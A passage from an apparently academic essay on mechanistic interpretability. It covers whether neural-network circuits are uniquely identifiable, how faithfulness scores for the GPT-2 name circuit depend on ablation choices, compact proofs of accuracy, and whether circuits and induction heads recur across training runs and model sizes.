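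A larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. But those layers were tiny, and the task was again a choice between two answers, so we don't know how many rival explanations would fit a language model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues reasonably think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

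### When the map does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to groups of units. More flexible alignment maps make it much harder to single out one decomposition. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it if the map can be any reversible function. The most important assumption is that no two inputs produce exactly the same activations in any layer. The proof covers the interventions researchers normally test, which use values the network or algorithm could reach on actual inputs.

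The reason is roughly that, if every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them. It can then compute the values of the algorithm's variables and write them into the new coordinates. After the swap, it can convert the result into activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The match is perfect even though the map, rather than the network, has done the algorithm's computation.

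Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. In a small network trained on the four-item task, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers and much less well in the third, which seemed to show where the network kept L and R. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, so the match no longer indicated where L and R were kept.

Sutter and colleagues' second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names appear. They tested Pythia models of four sizes, and only the two larger ones had learned the task. Non-linear maps gave a perfect match in all four models before training, when the weights were random. An untrained network can't complete these sentences, so the perfect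 score can't have measured how the network completes them.

### Ways to narrow the choice

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. The theorem then no longer applies, and the results look more sensible. In the largest Pythia model, the linear match improved during training at about the same time as the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they say they can't give a formal reason why it should favor linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so some of the score may come from the maps themselves.

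There is also good evidence that networks represent some features non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those. Requiring the map to be linear assumes that networks store information linearly, so a test that depends on this requirement can't confirm the assumption.

Another remedy is to require that the map generalise. A map that works by recognising particular inputs should fail on unfamiliar ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. This remedy seems more promising to me because it requires the map to predict something. But the non-linear maps had passed tests on new sentences as long as the names were familiar, so the strictness of the requirement depends on how different someone decides the new inputs must be.

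One could also deny that uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough if it lets us predict and control what the network does. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but make the same predictions. This is a fair reply for someone who wants to control one network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how many of 100 networks share a mechanism, because two explanations that agree about every output can still group the networks differently.

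Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address that problem directly. They set aside the search for the one right interpretation and ask when two interpretations count as the same. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. In the formal version, Π⁻¹(A) is the set of all implementations of an interpretation A that a chosen class of alignment maps Π allows. Two interpretations A₁ and A₂ are approximately equivalent if

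d_H(Π₁⁻¹(A₁), Π₂⁻¹(A₂)) < ε.

Here d_H is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, which is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other. If d_H is below ε, every implementation of either interpretation is within ε of some implementation of the other.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with a test that doesn't require knowing either interpretation:

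1. Make variants of each of the two networks by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged.
2. Check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The distance depends on how well a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other.
3. Score 1 if its own variant is at least as close, and 0 if the other network is closer. Do this in both directions, repeat it n times and add up the scores to get s.
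4. Compute the congruity, 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If both networks work in the same way, a variant should be the closer one only about half the time, so s is about n and congruity is about 1. If a variant is always closer, s is 2n and congruity is 0. If it is closer 70 per cent of the time, congruity is 0.6.

Sun and Toneva first applied the test to networks whose procedures they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They then tested language models that complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Other researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for these sentences and Pythia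 models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

These results are encouraging, and congruity could spare researchers from interpreting every network separately. But it doesn't remove the earlier choices. Researchers still have to identify a circuit before making variants, and Méloux's networks had many. Sun and Toneva also recognise that if Π contains every possible map, Sutter's result applies and any circuit implements any interpretation. Their definition therefore needs a restriction on the maps as much as causal abstraction does.

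### What a count of mechanisms depends on

The fraction of GPT-2's features that recur across autoencoders has a definite value only once we fix the type and size of the dictionary and the rule for matching features. Gerasimov and colleagues report that 81 per cent of latents are stable with one type of autoencoder and 52 per cent with another. Raising the similarity threshold lowers both figures. The model is the same throughout, and nothing about it makes one of these figures the true fraction.

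The same holds for circuits and algorithms, and it affects whether a mechanism explains anything by Krickel's standard. In the earlier example of 100 training runs, circuit A produced behaviour P in 8 of the 10 networks that showed P. This made A the most common source of P, and so its explanation. Suppose a stricter rule divides A into four types, each of which occurs in five networks and produces P in two of them and Q in three, and that one other circuit produces the remaining two cases of P. The four types and the other circuit then produce two cases of P each, so none is the most common source. Each type of A also still leads to Q more often than to P. All four types therefore fail both of Krickel's conditions, although the networks are the same as before.

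An approximate standard of sameness doesn't always sort networks into distinct groups. Suppose two networks count as the same if the distance between them is below 1. If A is 0.8 from B, and B is 0.8 from C, then A and C may be 1.6 apart. B would then count as the same as both A and C, but A and C wouldn't count as the same as each other, so we couldn't say whether there is one type or two. Real models may behave like this. Sun and Toneva found that two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and they don't know why. To count types, researchers need a rule for forming groups as well as a measure of distance.

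Comparisons between networks also need a baseline. Paulo and Belrose found only 42 per cent agreement between two autoencoders trained on a single model. If a researcher trained one autoencoder on each of two language models and found that 40 per cent of the latents matched under a similarly strict rule, the models might not differ at all.

Such counts are still not arbitrary once researchers have fixed their conventions, and some comparisons hold under many conventions. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the ordinary GPT-2 and on one with random weights. Over a wide range of similarity thresholds, many latents were stable for the trained model and very few for the random one, though the exact percentages depended on the threshold.

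## From a circuit to a number over many inputs

If researchers have settled these conventions for one network and agree on its circuit for some task, the network's average performance on that task should be the easiest population-level regularity to explain mechanistically, since every input passes through the same weights. In most studies, researchers run the circuit on many inputs and measure how much of the network's average performance it reproduces. A few researchers have instead tried to calculate the average from the network's structure.

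### A circuit that picks the right name

The most studied circuit in a language model belongs to GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, as with the sentence about Juana and Kristi. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and its main heads work in three steps:

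1. Duplicate-token heads, at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Some of the other heads help detect the repeated name. A few, the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues guess that they keep the model from being too confident.

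Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour with the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name the higher score in 99.3 per cent of the sentences, but the right name's average probability was only 49 per cent, because other words could also come next.

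To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average over sentences built from the same template with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name occurs twice but keeps the grammar. They left the model's layers of ordinary units running, so the circuit's results include whatever those layers contribute. If f(C(X); X) is the circuit's logit difference on a sentence X, its average is

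F(C) = E[f(C(X); X)].

The circuit's average was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. This percentage is its faithfulness score.

Wang and colleagues got the 87 per cent by running the reduced model on many sentences, not by deducing it from the three steps. The score shows which attention heads the average mostly depends on. This partly explains the average, but the three steps would describe a network with an average of 2 or 6 just as well.

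The steps are more useful for predicting how the average will change. Since the circuit finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, it should have trouble when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases instead of 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John, performance improved slightly. The mechanism predicted the direction of the change, though not its size. (Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.)

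### What an average hides

An average of 90 per cent can mean that a circuit reproduces nine tenths of the model's behaviour on every input, or all of it on nine inputs in ten. Suppose that a model has a logit difference of 4 on each of ten sentences, and that we test three invented circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B | Circuit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit differences | 3.6 on all ten | 4 on nine, 0 on one | 7.2 on five, 0 on five |
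| Average, as a share of the model's | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average squared gap from the model | 0.16 | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| Sentences where it prefers the right name | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Sentences where it beats the model | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Circuit A is a slightly weak copy of the model. Circuit B is missing something needed for one sentence, and circuit C is a bad explanation whose errors cancel out.

The real circuit partly shares circuit C's problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) scored its faithfulness on individual sentences in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual sentences.

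The extreme scores arise because a small error becomes a large percentage when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Suppose a model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3.6 and 0.5. The circuit is off by 0.4 both times, but it scores 90 per cent on the first sentence and 500 per cent on the second. Its overall score is 100 per cent if we average the logit differences before dividing, as Wang and colleagues did, but 295 per cent if we average the two percentages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also raised the real circuit's score substantially.

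*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found the same pattern in other tasks. The worst percentages came from sentences on which the full model's response was close to zero, while the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the response was strong. The paper also found that when a model responds more strongly to a sentence, the most important connections account for most of the increase, so the minor connections outside the circuit matter relatively more when the response is weak. It calls the variation between sentences "largely benign".

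Comparing averages seems right if we want to know whether the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. It is less reassuring if we want to explain the model's error rate, because the model makes mistakes where its logit difference is near zero or below. A gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the model hardly matters on a sentence where the model's logit difference is 3.56, but it can reverse the answer where the difference is 0.3. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name in 0.7 per cent of sentences, and a circuit could reproduce 87 per cent of the average logit difference without explaining any of those errors.

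### What replaces the missing parts

A faithfulness score also depends on what researchers put in place of the components they remove. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then varied the procedure for the name circuit:

- Cutting individual connections, instead of replacing the whole output of a head, gave much higher scores.
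- Replacing outputs with values from a single other sentence, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores.
- Ablating at every word, and not only at the positions outside the circuit's description, also lowered the score.

The version that cuts connections at specific positions best matches Wang's description of the circuit. That version's median score was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit alone typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

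Part of this variation comes from researchers asking different questions without noticing. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its correct circuit is known. One of its connections carries only the positions of words, which are the same for every input. If we replace the connection's value with its value on another input, nothing changes, and the connection seems irrelevant. If we set it to zero, the model loses the position information and fails. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking position is part of the task.

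Craver and Kaplan make this point about contrasts for explanation in general. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences tests an explanation of why GPT-2 small outputs "Mary" instead of "John". Setting them to zero also tests an explanation of why it outputs a name at all. Both are reasonable to explain, but there is no reason to expect one circuit to get the same score on both.

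### Parts that stand in for each other

Researchers who use ablation assume that removing a part shows how much it matters. Wang and colleagues removed all the name-mover heads at once and found, to their surprise, that the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had started copying the name. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". They suspect dropout is the cause, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

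*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this kind of self-repair, which some researchers call the hydra effect, as a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough for the effect. Overdetermination is also one reason a network may not have a single correct explanation. Suppose either of two heads can produce the whole answer alone. Removing either one leaves the answer intact, but removing both eliminates it. We therefore can't divide the average into a contribution from each head by removing them one at a time, whereas the average current through a membrane is the sum of what its channels carry.

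The name movers still produce the answer when they are present. When Wang and colleagues changed only the direct path from these heads to the output and held the other heads fixed, the logit difference dropped sharply. Millière and Buckner's definition of a direct cause requires this kind of intervention. The 5 per cent instead describes what the network would do without the name movers.

Self-repair also makes faithfulness a poor test of whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, and its average logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, closer than that of the circuit they proposed. They therefore added a test in which they remove the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compare the two. The circuit and the model stayed close for most choices of heads, but when they searched for the worst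 choices, they found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Other parts of the model can evidently do much of the task, and they could not say what most of those sets of heads had in common.

### Tests against a baseline

Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether 87 per cent is a good score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits, two of them compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. They began with three strict requirements:

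- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- **Independence:** once we remove the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a randomly added one.

Both compiled circuits met all three requirements. An induction circuit in a very small transformer met the last two, and a circuit for completing documentation in computer code met only minimality. The name circuit met none, and neither did another circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes phrases like "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. About 20 per cent of the name circuit's connections and about half of the year circuit's could be removed with little effect.

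The equivalence test can be misleading. In the invented example, circuit A would fail because it is always slightly worse than the model, while circuit C would pass because it is far too strong on half the inputs and useless on the other half. Passing is impressive only if the gap between the circuit and the model is also small on individual inputs.

Shi and colleagues also used a less strict test, which compares a circuit with random circuits in the same model. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. This is good evidence that its heads are especially important to the task, though they don't fully account for the model's behaviour. A random circuit of that size can still leave out one of the few connections the task needs.

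*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing the network itself with one whose weights are random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to emotions. Similarly, when BERT, an early language model, has random weights, a simple classifier can still use its activations to predict better than chance whether a film review is positive. Random weights scramble the text, but the activations still carry information about its words, which the classifier can use.

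The remedy is to run the same analysis on several randomised copies and report how far the trained network's score exceeds theirs. Twenty copies are enough for a result at the usual 5 per cent level, because the probability that the trained network would beat all of them by chance is at most 1 in 21. The comparison works less well for faithfulness percentages. A random network does not favour the right name, so its average logit difference should be close to zero, and dividing by it would give the same extreme percentages that Wu and colleagues explained.

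### Different samples, different circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also argues that a circuit is an estimate from a finite sample of inputs, so it should come with a margin of error. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured that margin for circuits selected by an algorithm. Such algorithms score each connection by how much it affects the output, average the scores over a dataset, and keep the highest-scoring connections.

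In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection typically varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With a popular approximate method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The averages can still be reliable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent inputs has a standard error of 5 per cent of the mean. But when an algorithm chooses between connections whose averages are nearly equal, a small change in the sample can change which one it selects.

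Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and reran the algorithm each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion weights. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72 per cent of their connections. Changing the algorithm's settings could reduce the overlap much further. In one Llama model, two versions of the method produced circuits with six and nine connections for the name task, and these had only one connection in common, an overlap of 0.07.

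Both circuits in this last result were poor: each gave a different answer from the full model on about 69 per cent of inputs. Poor estimates can easily disagree, so we can't infer from this result whether good ones would.

Wu and colleagues show that some of the instability comes from the algorithm. The usual method estimates a connection's importance by changing the input in small steps, and assumes the connection's activation changes by the same amount at each step. When they used the actual change instead, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, in models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

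Differences between templates persisted with a better algorithm. For subject-verb agreement, where "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped a good deal within each group but hardly at all between groups. An average over all the templates therefore combines at least two mechanisms and depends on how many sentences of each kind the dataset contains.

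Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed their circuits less than redrawing the sample did, with an average overlap of 0.80. The two claims may be compatible, because a circuit averaged over a mixture of templates can stay much the same even if each template uses a different circuit.

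Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. This could be useful for controlling a model, but every task would then have one circuit by definition. Krickel ruled out this kind of definition by requiring that we identify contexts without looking at which mechanism is operating. To explain a model's average on a task that people care about, we have to specify the task before looking inside the model.

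### Proving an accuracy from the weights

The methods so far measure a circuit's average by running it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried instead to derive a number from the mechanism. Their networks have a single attention head and about 8,300 weights. Each network reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks with different seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

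The head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the input is 46, 46, 46 and 51, the 51 gets over 99 per cent of the attention. If it is 50, 50, 50 and 51, the 51 gets only about 53 per cent, so we expect inputs with several numbers just below the largest to be the hardest.

Gross and colleagues use this understanding to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some value b. The proof consists of a program that calculates b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the program never returns a value above the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

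The longest proof runs the network on all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding at all. Shorter proofs use the mechanism to skip most of the work:

| What the proof does | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
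| Also treats numbers well below the largest as a single worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replaces attention and the direct path from input to output with simple approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Also uses cruder limits on the errors of those approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof works because attention computes a weighted average. An input with four different numbers mixes the effects of simpler inputs that have the same largest number and the same last number. If the network gets all those simpler inputs right, it must get the original right too. This proof takes about four million times less computation than checking every input, and it lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Most of that gap comes from inputs on which the proof can't rule out a mistake, since the network gets only 0.08 per cent of inputs wrong.

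The guarantees get weaker as the proofs get shorter, because a shorter proof has to use the worst case for whatever it doesn't calculate. Suppose that on every input, one of two parts of a network contributes 10 points to the right answer and the other contributes 0, but which part contributes the 10 varies. The total is always 10. But if we take the worst case for each part separately, we get 0 for both, so we can only guarantee a total of 0. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by separating out what two parts have in common before they look for the worst case. Without this step, the guarantee in the third row of the table falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

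Better understanding also improves the guarantee when the proof stays the same length. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on a score that rises with the size of a number, and in one group of these proofs, networks that fit the assumption more closely tended to get better guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore recommend compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. The tightness of the bound measures the explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof measures its simplicity.

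For a very small network, then, a mechanism can yield a quantity that holds over a whole population of inputs. The description "attends to the largest number and copies it" explains why such a short calculation is enough, but the program also needs the weights to produce the 95.3 per cent, and each of the 151 networks gets its own figure. It also helps that the inputs form a finite set in which every combination is equally likely.

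Gross and colleagues doubt that the method will extend easily to larger networks, because small unexplained errors add up. For example, the network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and a simple approximation to the product is quite accurate. But if we approximate each matrix separately and assume the errors combine in the worst possible way, the upper bound on the total error is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof gives no useful guarantee.

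The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose a network has 20 layers and our description of each may be off by up to 5 per cent. If the errors are all in the same direction, the result can be off by as much as 165 per cent, since 1.05²⁰ is about 2.65. If they are independent and equally likely to go either way, the result is typically off by about 22 per cent. A proof has to allow for the 165 per cent error unless it shows that the errors are not all in the same direction. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they aren't, and suggest settling for arguments about the typical case.

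### Estimating an average without a proof

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that funded Gross's project, has taken up this approach. Its researchers want to estimate a network's average output from its weights, and they compare this estimate with one from sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. The sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many runs. A mechanistic estimate succeeds if it is at least as accurate as a sampling estimate that uses the same amount of compute.

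A single unit illustrates how we can calculate an average output without running the network. Suppose the unit outputs 3x + 4y when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and that x and y are independent and follow the standard bell curve. Then 3x + 4y also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the unit's average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Sampling would take about 21,000 runs to estimate this average with a standard error of 1 per cent.

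Each unit in the next layer adds up the outputs of many such units. If those outputs are nearly independent and none of them dominates, the distribution of their sum is again close to a bell curve. We can then work out its mean and standard deviation and repeat the calculation layer by layer. The current through a thousand ion channels is predictable for the same reason. In both cases, correlations can make the prediction wrong, so a good method has to track the ones that affect the result.

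*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that a mechanistic estimate can be more efficient than sampling for multilayer perceptrons, which McCracken and colleagues also studied, when the layers are wide and the weights are random. It leaves open whether a mechanistic estimate can match sampling's efficiency when the network is very deep, or when it is narrow and the estimate must be increasingly precise.

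A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no mechanism in Machamer's sense of parts organised to do a job. "Mechanistic" here means only that the estimate comes from the weights. The result is more like deriving the pressure of a gas from its molecules. It shows that we can calculate an average over inputs from a network's parts, but it does not yet show that understanding a learned circuit makes the calculation possible.

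Trained networks are harder because training gives their weights structure that random weights lack. A natural strategy is to find that structure and treat the rest as random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* suggests that this will probably require information about how the network was trained, since the finished weights may not reveal which of their patterns matter. If so, even the average output of one finished network, which seems to need only a constitutive explanation, would in practice need an etiological one as well.

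The paper also conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can match any other procedure for estimating an average, and proposes testing this on other problems, such as the average behaviour of cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules). Language models pose a further difficulty because the calculation for a single unit began with a formula for how often each input occurs. Nobody has such a formula for ordinary text, and researchers can only collect examples of it.

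## Whether mechanisms recur across training runs and models

Findings about a circuit in GPT-2 small apply to other networks only if those networks contain it too. Interpretability researchers use the term "universality" for the idea that different networks contain the same circuits, and they test it by comparing networks that differ in seed, size or amount of training. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways a mechanism might recur. Parts of two networks may do the same job, form at the same stage of training, sit at the same depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. Evidence for one of these similarities doesn't establish the others.

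### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training and found that induction heads form suddenly. To detect them, they gave each network a random sequence of word-pieces twice in a row and measured how strongly each head, at each word-piece in the repeat, attended to the one that had followed it the first time. In networks with more than one layer, some heads' scores rose sharply after about 2.5 to 5 billion word-pieces of training text, which was only 1 or 2 per cent of training for the large networks.

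In the same window, the networks became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the loss was at the 500th word-piece than at the 50th. In networks of very different sizes, this gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the typical probability of the right word-piece is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. One-layer networks never formed induction heads and never gained much from context.

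The average loss curve has a small bump at this point, which doesn't show what changed, but predictions of individual words are more informative. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the networks got better at finishing the name "Dursley" once it had already occurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that copies whatever came next last time explains both changes, whereas general progress in prediction wouldn't explain the second.

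The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads cause in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues point out that both might depend on something else that networks learn at the same time, such as how to combine the work of different layers. Ablation helps only partly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that removing a head from a trained network shows that the network needs the head at that point, but doesn't show that the ability developed because the head formed.

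To test that, Olsson and colleagues made it easier for the heads to form. An induction circuit normally needs two layers, because a head in an earlier layer has to supply each position with information about the preceding word-piece. They changed the design so that any head could use this information directly. One-layer networks then developed in-context learning, and deeper networks developed it earlier than usual. This is fairly good evidence, though the change may also have made other useful computations easier. For large networks, the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning remained correlational.

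A test on the finished network can also miss parts that mattered earlier. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network that learned to pick the right label from examples in its input. For a while it chose at random between the two labels it had just seen, and then its loss fell suddenly to nearly zero as induction circuits formed. In the finished network, cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, from 99.99 per cent. Earlier in training, those heads had helped reduce the loss.

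### Predicting when they form

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion word-pieces turns out to depend on how researchers train the network. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of texts in each update of the weights, B, and the length of each text in word-pieces, C. They found that induction heads start to form after about

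N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

word-pieces, where T is a fitted constant of about 570,000. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and adding model size to the formula didn't improve it significantly. They repeated six of the settings with three seeds each, and the starting points hardly moved.

For texts of 1,024 word-pieces each, the formula predicts that induction heads start to form after about 46 million word-pieces, or 2,800 updates, when each update uses 16 texts. With 512 texts per update, the prediction is 407 million word-pieces but only 780 updates. Using more texts per update therefore makes the heads form after fewer updates but more total text.

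The formula describes a precise regularity across training runs, but it isn't derived from the circuit. Aoyama and colleagues fitted its exponents to their measurements, much as Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the behaviour of n, m and h. The formula predicts when induction heads will form, but it doesn't explain why the exponent on B is 0.63.

### Neurons, heads and algorithms

Evidence for recurrence is weakest at the level of single units. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. For each unit in one model, they found the unit in each other model whose activity correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens. To correct for chance matches, they subtracted the best correlation obtained with random mixtures of units. The average excess was above 0.5 for only 1.3 per cent of units in GPT-2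 medium (1,253 of 98,304) and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 small.

Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold separates universal units from the others, but most of the units that met their chosen threshold had a recognisable function. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, reports that over 80 per cent of universal units were still universal at later stages of training, and that ablating them raised the loss significantly.

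Given these low percentages, an explanation in terms of particular units will rarely apply to a network trained from another seed, even when the design and training data are identical. The networks may still work the same way, since two networks could share a feature without sharing any unit.

Attention heads recur more clearly, though the similarity is mainly in when they form. Trott looked for heads that attend to the preceding token in 36 Pythia models, nine seeds at each of four sizes. Induction circuits need such a head for their first step. In nearly all the models, these heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, and a single curve fitted to all 36 explained 95 per cent of the variance in how strongly the top head attended to the preceding token. The layer these heads appeared in varied much more, and larger models developed them somewhat earlier. Trott measured only where the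 heads attend, which doesn't establish what they contribute to the output.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares maps of the internal structure of four small models that differ only in their random seed. The overall layout is very similar in all four, but there are smaller differences whose source is unknown.

Networks that develop similarly can still behave differently on individual inputs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was usually close across seeds of the same size, though two runs were outliers. Individual answers to multiple-choice questions were much less consistent. The paper measured agreement between runs with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the score settled at about 0.5. If there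 are four options and networks choose each equally often, two networks with that score give the same answer to about 62 per cent of questions.

The strongest evidence for a recurring algorithm comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They traced circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task, which Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small, was choosing between names. In the models that learned this task, name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, at about the same time as the models became able to do it.

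Different heads did this job later in training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but the model's performance didn't drop. Other heads took over, perhaps through the kind of self-repair that Wang and colleagues found when they removed name movers.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too. They worked out the steps of the finished circuit and tested each one at earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the heads they thought responsible by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute. This ratio was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that write the answer. It stayed steady once the circuit had formed, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion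 weights.

A network can therefore keep an algorithm while replacing the parts that carry it out. But the algorithm recurs only in outline. A score of 50 per cent means that other heads account for half of the effect, and the 160-million-parameter model lacks the duplicate-token heads that larger ones use. Circuits also tend to contain more parts in larger models. The similarity is weaker still outside the Pythia family. Certain heads that suppress repeated words help the Pythia models choose the right name but hinder GPT-2 small, and Sun and Toneva's test separated the two families.

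Tigges and colleagues used one run at each size, so their result covers model size and training time but not variation across seeds. They also warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution. The name task and the other three are simple enough that nearly all these models eventually perform about equally well. When some runs learn a task and others don't, a single run per size can be seriously misleading.

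### Runs that fall into two groups

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes, accuracy was bimodal across seeds. Some runs got most of the longer sums right, others got most of them wrong, and few fell in between.

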